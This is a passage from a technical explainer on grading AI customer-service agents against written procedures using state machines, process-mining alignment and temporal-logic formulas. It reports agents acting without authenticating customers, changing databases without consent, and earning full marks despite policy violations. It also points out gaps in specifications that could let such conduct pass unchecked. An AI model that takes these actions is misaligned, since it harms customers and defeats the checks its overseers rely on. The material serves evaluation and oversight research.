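# Encoding written operating procedures as formal specifications for scoring agent trajectories

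## What it means to grade an agent by its procedure

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, such as a customer database or a payment system. Companies use agents to handle refunds, bookings and account questions, and usually give each one a written operating procedure that states which steps the agent must, may or must not take, in what order and under what conditions. Grading an agent by its procedure means comparing the steps it took with these rules, rather than checking whether the customer got the right refund. Some evaluators automate the comparison by rewriting the procedure in a formal language, as a state machine (a kind of flowchart) or as formulas of temporal logic (a logic of order in time), and having a program check the log of the agent's actions against it.

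### Tool calls and trajectories

An agent works in a loop until the conversation ends. On each turn, the language model receives the conversation so far and a list of available tools, and it produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software executes the call and appends the result to the conversation. A trajectory, which many papers call a trace, is the ordered record of one such run, including the tool calls, their results and any logged messages.

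*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for checking trajectories against rules, represents a run as a sequence of tool calls $\langle c_0, \dots, c_{n-1} \rangle$. Each call is a tuple $c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i)$ of name, arguments, result and position. The sequence leaves out messages to and from the customer. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of repeated runs on the same tasks, instead treats each turn of the agent as a step, which includes whatever the agent wrote, any tools it called, and the tool result or customer reply that followed. The difference matters because you can't tell from a list of tool calls whether the agent followed a rule about asking the customer something.

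*Divergent Paths* also gives a reason to grade each run separately. Three models each attempted 200 customer-service tasks 50 times, and 94 to 123 of those tasks, depending on the model, had both successes and failures. Compliance with a rule probably varies similarly from run to run.

### The returns desk

An invented example makes this concrete. An agent staffs the returns desk of an online shop, and the shop has given it six rules:

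- R1: Confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before opening an order.
- R2: Before changing an order, state the change and get the customer's explicit yes.
- R3: Refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account.
- R4: Refunds above 200 dollars need a supervisor's approval, unless the maker has recalled the item.
- R5: After a refund, send a confirmation before the conversation ends.
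- R6: If the customer seems distressed, slow down and offer a human colleague.

The agent has seven tools.

| Tool and arguments | Effect and result |
|---|---|
| find_customer(email) or find_customer(name, postcode) | Looks up an account; returns the customer's ID and any gift cards on file, or "not found" |
| get_order(order_id) | Opens an order; returns its owner, items, prices and payment method |
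| check_recall(item_id) | Returns whether a recall covers the item |
| request_approval(order_id, amount) | Puts a refund to a supervisor; returns "approved" or "declined" |
| refund(order_id, amount, method) | Pays money back; the only tool here that changes an order |
| send_confirmation(customer_id, order_id) | Emails the customer a confirmation |
| transfer_to_human(reason) | Hands the conversation to a colleague |

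Suppose a customer writes in to return a coffee machine, and gives her email address and an order number. A compliant trajectory could look like this:

| Step | Event | Arguments or content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_customer | email: ana@example.com | customer C81, no gift cards |
| 2 | get_order | order_id: 5512 | owner C81; item M7, coffee machine, 240 dollars; card ending 4410 |
| 3 | check_recall | item_id: M7 | no recall |
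| 4 | request_approval | order_id: 5512, amount: 240 | approved |
| 5 | message to customer | states a refund of 240 dollars to the card ending 4410 and asks for a yes or no | |
| 6 | message from customer | an explicit yes | |
| 7 | refund | order_id: 5512, amount: 240, method: card ending 4410 | success |
| 8 | send_confirmation | customer_id: C81, order_id: 5512 | sent |

The lookup at step 1 comes before the order is opened, so R1 holds. Steps 5 and 6 satisfy R2. The card is the one she paid with (R3), the supervisor approved a refund that needed approval (R4), and the confirmation went out (R5). Judging from the log, R6 never applied.

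If the agent swaps steps 1 and 2, it opens order 5512 from the number alone and looks up the customer afterwards. It still refunds the right amount to the right card, and the shop's database ends in the same state, but the agent has broken R1. No harm followed in this run because the person asking did own the order. The next person may have read the order number off a discarded parcel, and an agent that works in this order will show them a stranger's purchases. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test in which a customer asked to return a digital camera, and the agent opened the order and disclosed its details without authenticating anyone, even though a second model was there to guard against policy violations.

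The same gap exists outside customer service. Elkoussy and Perez show two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code base. In one, the agent searched and read the relevant file before answering, while in the other it gave the identical answer from memory without opening any files. A grader who looks only at the answers can't tell the runs apart.

### The test environments

Many of the studies that encode written policies take them from two customer-service test environments. The original is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), built at the company Sierra. A language model plays the customer from instructions the agent can't see, and the agent has database tools and a written policy to follow. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail policy has rules that closely resemble R1 to R3. The agent must authenticate the customer by email or by name and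 zip code, get an explicit yes before changing the database, and send refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

Scoring in τ-bench ignores most of the trajectory. The reward is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct database for that task, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as a price. Each task has only one correct final database by design, so grading needs no humans. Yao and colleagues note that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent might issue a return without the customer's confirmation and still receive that reward. The tools catch some violations (a payment ID that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error), but the software does not enforce many of the rules.

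The τ-bench paper tested gpt-4o, then a leading model, with the policy deleted from its instructions. The model's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail, but from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline domain, where the rules are odder. The paper takes the retail result as a sign that the agent's successes came mostly from common sense. Since an agent that had never seen the retail rules scored nearly as well as one that had, the retail score also can't be a good measure of rule-following.

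*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the environment with a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as an airplane-mode switch on a mock phone. It lists five kinds of success criterion: a comparison of databases, assertions about the final state, plain-language assertions about the conversation, a check that the agent communicated required information, and a check that the expected tool calls occur in the trajectory. Each task uses some subset of these, and telecom uses only the assertions about the final state. The check on tool calls comes closest to grading a procedure, but as described, it covers only whether the calls are present, not their order. *PolicyGuide* (2026) summarizes each τ²-bench task as one where the agent must either refuse or act correctly.

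In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned full marks on τ²-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the model's most common violation, accounting for 449 of 723 instances over all its runs, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the policy forbids but which harms nobody. In their leading example, they also fault the agent partly for not re-reading the reservations after cancelling two of them. That step comes from a plan that a language model predicted for the task, and the airline policy that Yao and colleagues published doesn't require it. Other findings are more serious. In seven instances, another model, o4-mini, proceeded with account changes without authenticating the customer.

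*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues in which 8 to 17% of database-changing calls in the airline domain violated the policy even though the final state was right. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for such cases, in which the agent completes the task through violations that a production system would have to reject.

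Agents also often obey every prohibition and still fail the task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes 165 tasks with at least one explicit prohibition. Sixteen model runs over these tasks produced 2,640 attempts. The agent respected every prohibition in 2,408 attempts but failed 644 of those for some other reason. An agent that does nothing breaks few prohibitions, so a procedural score can complement an outcome score but can't replace it.

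### Checkers and judges

An encoding is the formal version of a procedure, written as a state machine, a set of formulas or ordinary code. A checker is a program that takes a trajectory and an encoding and returns a verdict. To check R1, it scans backwards from every get_order call for a successful find_customer call that returned the order's owner, and reports a violation if there is none. The same trajectory always gets the same verdict, and the checker can identify the step that broke the rule.

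The usual alternative is to give a language model the transcript, and perhaps the policy, and ask it to judge whether the agent did well. Sharma and colleagues' tool is of this kind because language models do the grading, even though it first extracts explicit rules. A language model judge can read tone and recognise that "go ahead, please" means yes, but nobody quite knows what its scores measure.

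Im measured this on 2,160 runs in the airline and retail domains. The judge, a small model that saw the transcript without the policy, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's own score on only 56.2%. Almost all of the disagreement came from leniency, with the judge passing 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. In a sample of 120 runs, human annotators confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should not have. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. A stronger model passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

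Im compares the judge with a rule-based check that makes no model call and compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one happened. The check caught all 11 cases, but an unexpected database change was part of the definition of those cases, so it could hardly have missed them. It also relies on the benchmark's answer key for each task and ignores the order of steps, so it isn't a procedure checker. These limits don't affect the finding about the judge, which is that a verdict can be almost perfectly repeatable and still miss the violations that matter most.

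Repeatability doesn't make a checker right either. If the encoding is wrong, the checker will be wrong in the same way every time.

### How an encoding goes wrong

A checker raises a false alarm when it marks a compliant trajectory as a violation, and it misses a violation when it passes a non-compliant trajectory. Let $P$ be the set of trajectories that the written procedure permits and $E$ the set that the encoding permits. A checker that applies the encoding faithfully raises false alarms on $P \setminus E$ and misses violations on $E \setminus P$. Translation loss is any difference between the two sets.

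Kamath and colleagues encode the τ-bench rules that R1 and R3 echo. Their identity rule lets the agent open an order only after a successful lookup by email whose result matches the order's owner. The policy also allows lookup by name and zip code, so on its own the encoding raises a false alarm on every customer who identifies herself that way. Their refund rule allows a payment method if it matches the one on the order or if its identifier contains the string "gift_card", but the prose requires the gift card to be an *existing* one. Inside τ-bench the difference is harmless, because the tools reject payment methods that aren't in the customer's profile. At a returns desk whose refund tool made no such check, a refund to somebody else's gift card would pass.

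Both errors were made by careful researchers encoding rules that are about as clear as written rules get. So it's reasonable to ask of any encoding what the translation lost and in which direction. A harder question is whether $P$ has a definite boundary at all. Im's two annotators read the same policy document, and they agreed with each other least on policy compliance.

Another question is who writes the encoding. The people who know what R4 is for, such as the manager who set the 200-dollar limit, mostly don't write formulas, and those who do may never have handled a return. Language models are an obvious choice to translate between them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), calls specification the bottleneck and reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations from plain language into PDDL, a formal language for planning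 problems, had the right meaning. Those percentages may not apply to operating procedures, which are not planning problems, but translations of procedures probably fail in the same way. The survey describes output that is usually well-formed but often has the wrong meaning.

Some rules resist encoding altogether. R1 concerns events that the log records, but R6 depends on whether the customer *seems* distressed, which no tool at the returns desk reports. The published policies have similar rules. Both τ-bench domains forbid the agent to give "subjective recommendations or comments", and Sharma and colleagues' judge marked an agent down under that rule for telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense" after the cancellations. That may be a subjective comment, but a supervisor might equally call it ordinary politeness, and someone would have to decide which before a formula could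 apply the rule.

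## Procedures as flowcharts and state machines

Most people would draw the returns desk's rules as a flowchart: confirm who the customer is, open the order, get approval if the refund is large, pay it, and send the confirmation. A finite-state machine is a precise version of such a flowchart, and a program can run a trajectory through it one event at a time.

### A machine for R1, R4 and R5

A deterministic finite-state machine has five parts, $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$. $Q$ is a finite set of states, and $\Sigma$ is a finite alphabet whose letters are the kinds of event the machine distinguishes. The transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and letter. $q_0$ is the start state, and $F \subseteq Q$ is the set of accepting states. To check a sequence $w_1 \dots w_n$, a program starts at $q_0$, computes $q_i = \delta(q_{i-1},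 w_i)$ for each letter in turn, and accepts the sequence if $q_n$ is in $F$.

For a conversation about a single order, R1, R4 and R5 depend on three facts: whether the agent has confirmed the customer's identity, whether an approval or a recall has cleared a large refund, and whether a refund still lacks its confirmation. Each state records these facts as three digits, so 110 means "identity confirmed, large refund cleared, no confirmation missing". This gives eight states, plus a ninth, X, for runs that have broken R1 or R4. Once a run is in X, every letter keeps it there. The start state is 000, and the accepting states are the four that end in 0.

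| Letter | Event in the log | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| id | find_customer returns the order's owner | first digit becomes 1 |
| open | get_order | unchanged if the first digit is 1, otherwise X |
| clear | request_approval returns "approved", or check_recall finds a recall | second digit becomes 1 |
| small | refund of 200 dollars or less | third digit becomes 1 |
| large | refund above 200 dollars | third digit becomes 1 if the second is 1, otherwise X |
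| confirm | send_confirmation | third digit becomes 0 |
| other | anything else | unchanged |

The compliant run for the coffee machine goes through it like this:

| Step | Event | Letter | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_customer | id | 100 |
| 2 | get_order | open | 100 |
| 3 | check_recall, no recall | other | 100 |
| 4 | request_approval, approved | clear | 110 |
| 5 | message to customer | other | 110 |
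| 6 | message from customer | other | 110 |
| 7 | refund, 240 dollars | large | 111 |
| 8 | send_confirmation | confirm | 110 |

The run ends in 110, so the machine accepts it. If the agent swaps steps 1 and 2, the first letter is "open" in state 000, and the run goes to X and stays there. If the log stops after step 7, the run ends in 111 and fails R5. R5 can't fail before the log ends, because the agent could still send the email.

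This machine already has a translation loss. It accepts every later refund after one approval, so an agent that pays out 240 dollars twice on one approval passes. Resetting the second digit after each large refund would fix that, but it would wrongly flag an agent that checks a recall once when a customer returns two units of the recalled product. One check is enough there because a recall doesn't expire. The proper fix is to track approval and recall in separate digits, which doubles the number of states from eight to sixteen.

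Another gap comes from the written procedure. An agent also passes if it refunds 150 dollars without looking anyone up or opening the order, and then sends a confirmation. The machine encodes R1 correctly, but R1 only restricts opening an order and should be rewritten.

### Replaying a log on a model

If an agent opens the order too early and then refunds 240 dollars without approval, the machine goes to X at the first event, and its verdict doesn't reflect the missing approval. Running a separate small machine for each rule would detect the missing approval. Researchers in process mining, which studies business processes through their event logs, went further and measured how far a log departs from a model, which they call conformance checking.

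Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, compare a log with a process model by replaying the log on the model. Their models are Petri nets, diagrams of tasks connected by places that can hold tokens. A task can happen when each place leading into it holds a token. It consumes one token from each of those places and puts one in each place that follows. To replay a log, a program performs the logged tasks in order. If a task lacks a token it needs, the program creates one and counts it as missing. The program counts any token still in the net at the end as remaining.

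Their example is an invented insurance company. For a high-value claim, staff must consult an expert before checking liability. When a log skips the expert, the liability check lacks its token and the consultation's own token is never used, so the case has one missing and one remaining. Summed over all cases, with $m$ missing, $r$ remaining, $c$ consumed and $p$ produced tokens, the fitness of the log is

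$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m}{c}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r}{p}\right).$$

In one log of 1,459 cases, 51 skip the expert. Then $m = r = 51$ and $c = p = 10{,}666$, so fitness is about 0.995. But the expert is required only for the 252 high-value claims, so staff skipped a required step in a fifth of them. An agent's score would be diluted in the same way, because most of its steps are routine. A better figure to report is the share of runs with no deviation among those where the rule applies.

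A model can also have high fitness because it allows too much. Rozinat and van der Aalst show one that allows its tasks in any order, so it perfectly fits every log made up of those tasks. The equivalent for agents is a checker that never flags a violation.

They also point out that a mismatch may come from an error in the model. In the insurance example, their first guess is that the model lacks an option to skip the expert, though they leave the decision to someone who knows the business. An operating procedure is a set of instructions, so the first presumption should be that the agent made the error. Still, if many otherwise careful runs deviate at the same point, it's worth rereading the procedure to see whether the encoding is too strict.

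### Alignment

Rozinat and van der Aalst acknowledge that replay can count a whole series of missing events the same as a single one. Alignment avoids this by comparing the log with complete paths through the model. In *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen pair the events of a log with the steps of a path. A matching pair has a penalty of 0, and each event or step without a match has a penalty of 1. The optimal alignment has the lowest total penalty over all paths from start to finish, and the A* shortest-path algorithm can find it.

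Take a flowchart of the returns desk in which the agent calls find_customer and then get_order. For a refund above 200 dollars, it next calls check_recall, and then request_approval unless there is a recall. It ends with refund and send_confirmation. An agent that opens the order too early and skips the approval produces this alignment:

| Log | Flowchart path | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| get_order | – | 1 |
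| find_customer | find_customer | 0 |
| – | get_order | 1 |
| check_recall: no recall | check_recall: no recall | 0 |
| – | request_approval: approved | 1 |
| refund, 240 dollars | refund above 200 dollars | 0 |
| send_confirmation | send_confirmation | 0 |

The total is 3, and no path has a lower one. Another alignment with the same total matches get_order instead and treats find_customer as the misplaced step, so the method can't determine which of the two the agent got wrong.

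The labels have to include each call's result. If a label were only "check_recall", the log would fit the path for recalled items at a cost of 2, and the diagnosis would not include the missing approval.

Standard costs also count edits without regard to harm. The swapped lookup costs 2 and the missing approval 1, though the shop might well care more about the approval. Van der Aalst and colleagues allow weights for this reason, noting that skipping a payment may deserve a much higher cost than skipping a minor check. But if a missing approval costs 10 and everything else still costs 1, the lowest-cost alignment switches to the path for recalled items, at a cost of 4. It discards the "no recall" result and inserts a recall that never happened. To prevent this, the evaluator would also have to assign high costs to inserting a recall or a smaller refund.

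Alignment has largely replaced replay. Berti and van der Aalst's *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) says that replay was abandoned after more advanced techniques arrived, but that those techniques scale poorly. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) still calls alignment the state of the art. Agent trajectories in customer service are usually short, so poor scaling probably matters less there, except when the procedure leaves the order of many steps open.

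### When steps may come in any order

Suppose the shop required $n$ items before each refund, such as a receipt, a photo and a serial number, and accepted them in any order. The items could arrive in $n!$ orders. Rozinat and van der Aalst give 120 orders for five parallel tasks and 40,320 for eight. A state machine needs only $2^n$ states, because it has to track which items have arrived but not their order.

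| Items | Possible orders | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 32 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 256 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 |

If the items had to arrive in one fixed order, $n + 1$ states would be enough. A Petri net gives each item its own parallel branch, so its size grows only linearly with $n$.

The number of states for the returns desk grows the same way when a customer asks about several orders at once. Identity takes one binary digit for the whole conversation, while clearance and owed confirmation each take one per order. With $k$ orders that makes $2^{1+2k}$ states besides X, or 128 for three orders.

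Checking a single run stays cheap however large the machine is, since each event causes one transition. Growth is mainly a problem for the people who write and review encodings. Nobody will draw 120 branches, so the author of a flowchart tends to pick one sensible order, and the checker then raises false alarms on all the others. Programmers avoid the problem by storing the digits as variables in ordinary code and never listing the states. (Software can also generate state machines from temporal-logic formulas.)

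### SOPBench

The best-known benchmark that grades agents against procedures written as code is SOPBench (SOP stands for standard operating procedure). A group based at the University of California, Santa Barbara first circulated it in March 2025 as *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), with 663 tasks in five domains: a bank, a motor vehicle department, a library, a healthcare provider and an online market. By June it had its present name, and *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described seven domains, 167 tools and more than 900 test cases. Amazon's *SOP-Bench* (2025) is a different benchmark that scores outcomes.

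Each task in SOPBench centres on a service action, the call that does what the customer wants, such as transferring money or renewing a vehicle registration. Conditions on that action each have one or more verification actions, which are calls that establish whether the condition holds. These conditions combine in four ways:

- Single: the vehicle must have valid insurance before the agent renews it.
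- And: to book a driving test, the user must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test.
- Or: a user can prove identity with a password or a social security number.
- Chain: to renew insurance, the agent first verifies that the user has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle has insurance.

The combinations can nest, and verification actions can have prerequisites of their own. The result is a directed graph whose nodes are actions and whose edges link each action to the verifications it requires. Most of the returns desk procedure fits this scheme. R4 becomes an "or" of three conditions: the refund is at most 200 dollars, a supervisor approved the refund, or a recall covers the item. R5 fits badly because it requires something after an action, while all four combinations specify what must hold before one. An encoder could make the confirmation a prerequisite for closing the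 conversation, but only if closing it were a logged action. Li and colleagues say that their framework mainly covers conditions a program can track, so R6 is outside its scope too.

The rules exist in two versions that share the same tools and database. In the prompt version, the agent reads them in plain language and nothing stops it from breaking them. The program version implements them in code and tests the conditions before every action. A run passes in the AgentOrca design only if it survives three checks:

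- Constraints: the agent never called a service action when the program version would have blocked it.
- Database: the final database matches the one that the program version produces.
- Action graph: the agent carried out every required verification before each service action.

The action graph catches lucky guesses. Suppose a user asks for a driving test, and the agent books it without looking up the user's age or knowledge test result. If the user happens to be 17 and has passed the knowledge test, the booking is permissible, so the run passes the constraint and database checks. Only the action graph shows that the agent had no grounds for the booking.

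Li and colleagues generate test cases by varying which conditions are met. For a service action with three conditions, one case satisfies all three, and others each violate one, so the agent should refuse. GPT-4o writes a matching customer request and database for each case, and they run the case to confirm the expected outcome. Because the cases include both permitted and forbidden actions, an agent can't score well by always refusing or always complying.

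### Scores, old and new

In the March 2025 version, GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, the only ones it was tested on because running it on everything cost too much. The most common failure was violating the action graph. When another model played a customer who kept pressing for a forbidden action, GPT-4o's pass rate on healthcare tasks fell from 82% to 53%.

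*FM SO.P* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates for 18 models on the seven-domain version. The best, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, passed 76% overall, but its results range from 95% in the university domain to 44% in the library domain. GPT-4o's overall pass rate drops to 62% because it passed only 40% in the new hotel domain. Its results in the original five domains are unchanged.

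SOPBench's task set has kept changing. Song, Yue and Pang (2026), in *ABSTRAL*, used a bank domain of 134 tasks, down from 153 in the first version. They list five pass criteria: the original three, plus no tool-call errors and a correct target action. GPT-4o's published score is 59% on that set and 65% on the earlier one. When they ran GPT-4o as a single agent through their own software, it passed 50% of a 40-task sample, and they attribute the gap to turns the software used for routing. Pass rates on SOPBench are therefore hard to compare across papers, because they depend on the version of the benchmark and the software around the model.

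These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but benchmarks with newer models still find a wide gap between reaching the right outcome and following the procedure. *CXBench* (2026) ran seven models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, on 120 customer-service tasks each. Of the 840 runs, 69% passed the outcome check, but only 14% passed both the outcome and process checks. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each passed the outcome check in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 22% and DeepSeek in 13%. A language model judge does part of the grading, so some of the process failures may be the judge's errors.

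*From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses deterministic grading. Its benchmark has 656 cases in six domains, and it counts a consequential action as supported only if the agent established every requirement before taking it, which is the idea behind SOPBench's action graph. Its own reference solutions all pass the evaluator. That is good evidence against the crudest false alarms, but checking whether the evaluator misses violations requires testing it on runs that break the rules.

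## Procedures as temporal-logic constraints

To express a procedure in temporal logic, the encoder writes one formula for each rule, and the agent may do anything that no formula forbids. In a flowchart, by contrast, a run fails if it leaves the permitted paths. With separate formulas, each rule gets its own verdict, so an early violation doesn't hide a later one the way it did in the nine-state machine.

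### The operators

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is the version of temporal logic suited to agent logs. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits it to a 2013 paper by De Giacomo and Vardi. LTLf has the same syntax as ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, but LTL describes infinite sequences. Dantas and colleagues use LTLf for agents because an agent's plan is a finite sequence.

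A trajectory of $n$ steps becomes a sequence $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{n-1}$, where $\pi_i$ is the set of propositions that are true at step $i$. For the returns desk, the propositions could include *id* (a customer lookup succeeds), *open* (the agent opens an order), *refund*, *confirm* (the agent sends the confirmation) and *transfer* (the agent hands over to a colleague). A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

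Take a run of three steps, *id*, *open* and *refund*, after which the log ends.

| Operator | True at step $i$ if | On the example run, at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\varphi$, next | step $i+1$ exists and $\varphi$ is true there | $\mathsf{X}\,open$ is true |
| $\mathsf{F}\varphi$, eventually | $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ or some later step | $\mathsf{F}\,refund$ is true, $\mathsf{F}\,confirm$ is false |
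| $\mathsf{G}\varphi$, globally | $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ and every later step | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg transfer$ is true, $\mathsf{G}\,\neg refund$ is false |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$, until | $\psi$ is true at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ to $j-1$ | $\neg refund\,\mathsf{U}\,open$ is true, with $j = 1$ |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$, weak until | $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ is true, or $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ and every later step | $\neg transfer\,\mathsf{W}\,confirm$ is true, though $\neg transfer\,\mathsf{U}\,confirm$ is false because no confirmation ever comes |

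The "next" operator $\mathsf{X}$ is always false at the last step, which has no successor. Suppose the shop bans two refunds in a row. The formula $\mathsf{G}(refund \to \mathsf{X}\,\neg refund)$ is false on the example run, which ends with its only refund, even though the run obeys the ban. The encoder needs the *weak next* operator $\mathsf{X}_w$, which is always true at the last step, as *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) explains. The two operators mean the same thing on infinite sequences, so someone who learned the logic there can easily use the wrong one.

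Tools also differ on how they treat next at the end of a run. Elkoussy and Perez use the strict version. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, check agent logs with a standard LTL model checker. The checker expects infinite sequences, so they add a final state that repeats forever and contains no tool events, which makes $\neg refund$ true there. The example run would therefore fail the ban on consecutive refunds, written with the ordinary $\mathsf{X}$, in the first system and pass it in the second.

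### R1 and R5 as formulas

R1 is a "not before" rule: the agent does not open an order until it has identified the customer.

$$\neg open\,\mathsf{W}\,id$$

R5 requires a confirmation after every refund:

$$\mathsf{G}(refund \to \mathsf{F}\,confirm)$$

The coffee-machine run satisfies both formulas. If the agent swaps its first two steps, *open* is true at step 0 before any *id*, and the first formula is false. R1 needs the weak until because the ordinary until would also require a lookup to happen at some point, which would wrongly flag a run where the customer only asks about opening hours.

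Both formulas assume that each step is one tool call. If a step is a whole turn, as in *Divergent Paths*, the agent could request the lookup and the order together. Then *id* and *open* are true at the same step, and the trajectory satisfies R1's formula, which forbids opening an order only at steps before the lookup, even though the agent requested the order before it had seen who the customer was. Fu and colleagues record each call and its return as separate events, which lets the encoder require the lookup's *return* to come before the *call* that opens the order.

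### Patterns

Most rules fit a small number of templates, so few encoders start from scratch. Declare, a language for describing business processes by constraints, provides such templates. Maja Pesic and Wil van der Aalst introduced it, according to *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015). Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett had compiled a similar catalogue of specification patterns for software verification in the late 1990s. Their patterns also have scopes, such as "after the first refund" or "between two refunds", which limit where in a run a pattern applies.

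Four patterns do most of the work:

| Pattern | Formula | At the returns desk |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of $a$ | $\mathsf{F}\,a$ | None of the six rules needs it; "the agent must look up every customer" would |
| Absence of $a$ | $\neg\mathsf{F}\,a$ | R3: no refund to a forbidden payment method |
| Precedence of $a$ before $b$ | $\neg b\,\mathsf{W}\,a$ | R1 |
| Response of $b$ to $a$ | $\mathsf{G}(a \to \mathsf{F}\,b)$ | R5 |

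Declare also has templates that count events. *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021) lists versions of existence that require at least $n$ occurrences and versions of absence that allow at most $m$, so a shop could use absence to limit agents to one refund per conversation. Branched Declare, described in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025), accepts a set of events in place of a single one. This suits R4, which requires either an approval or a recall before a large refund. Constraints can also include conditions on data. For example, an absence constraint in *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations in Event Logs* (2024) forbids deciding an application when the person's role is not "manager". R4's 200-dollar limit is also a condition on data.

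The choice of template matters for R4. The nine-state machine for the returns desk wrongly accepted any number of large refunds after one approval, and plain precedence makes the same error. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) gives a stricter template, alternate precedence:

$$(\neg b\,\mathsf{W}\,a) \wedge \mathsf{G}\big(b \to \mathsf{X}_w(\neg b\,\mathsf{W}\,a)\big)$$

With $a$ as an approval and $b$ as a large refund, every large refund needs a fresh approval. A recall doesn't expire, though, so it has to count differently. Operators that look backwards make this easy to write, and Fu and colleagues' language includes them. They are $\mathsf{O}$ (once, now or earlier), $\mathsf{Y}$ (at the previous step) and $\mathsf{S}$ (since):

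$$\mathsf{G}\big(large \to (\mathsf{O}\,recall \vee \mathsf{Y}(\neg large\,\mathsf{S}\,approved))\big)$$

Whenever the agent makes a large refund, it must have found a recall earlier, or an approval must have arrived since the previous large refund.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) notes that LTLf is strictly less expressive than regular expressions, which are equivalent to finite-state machines. The standard example of a property it can't express is parity, such as "the event happens an even number of times". Operating procedures rarely contain rules like that, so this limitation matters little in practice.

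### Which customer, which order

The formula $\neg open\,\mathsf{W}\,id$ has a serious gap. Once the agent has identified one customer, it can open every order in the shop without violating the formula. Suppose the agent identifies Ana, opens her order 5512, and then opens order 6120, which belongs to somebody else. The formula holds, because *id* was true before the agent opened either order.

The propositions need variables, so that the rule is about this order and its owner. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system that checks an agent's plans and tool calls against specifications of this kind. A trace in Soteria is a list of calls with their arguments and results, and each specification quantifies over those calls. One airline rule requires every cancellation to follow a lookup of the same reservation:

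$$\forall c_1 : \text{cancel}.\ \exists c_2 : \text{lookup}.\ \ c_2 \prec c_1 \wedge c_2.rid = c_1.rid$$

Here $c_2 \prec c_1$ means that $c_2$ happened earlier, and $rid$ is the reservation ID passed to each call. Without the second condition, an agent could look up one reservation and cancel another.

R1 in this form requires that for every get_order call there is an earlier find_customer call whose result is the owner of that order:

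$$\forall c_1 : \text{get\_order}.\ \exists c_2 : \text{find\_customer}.\ \ c_2 \prec c_1 \wedge c_2.result.customer = c_1.result.owner$$

R5 needs an identifier too, or a confirmation for one order would count for a refund on another. A Soteria rule for agents that handle files has the same structure. At some point after every write, the agent must read back a file at the same path.

Even careful encoders can leave out identifiers. Six of Soteria's 33 retail specifications require authentication before each kind of change to an order, but as written they check only that some customer lookup came earlier, not that it succeeded or found the order's owner. Another specification requires the order to appear in a customer profile that the agent has read, but none requires that profile to belong to the authenticated customer. An agent could therefore authenticate one customer, read another customer's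 profile by user ID, and then open and cancel the second customer's order without violating any of the 33 specifications.

He and colleagues report that Soteria's runs had no violations across 207 tasks. They counted violations with the same specifications that Soteria enforced, so this result could not have revealed a gap like that one.

### Unfinished runs

A checker may see a trajectory before it is over, either because it is monitoring a live agent or because the log stops early. There are then three possible verdicts. A formula is *satisfied* if it will hold however the run continues, *violated* if no continuation can make it hold, and *undecided* otherwise. Which verdicts are possible before the end depends on the pattern:

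| Pattern | Satisfied early? | Violated early? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of $a$ | Yes, once $a$ happens | No |
| Absence of $a$ | No | Yes, once $a$ happens |
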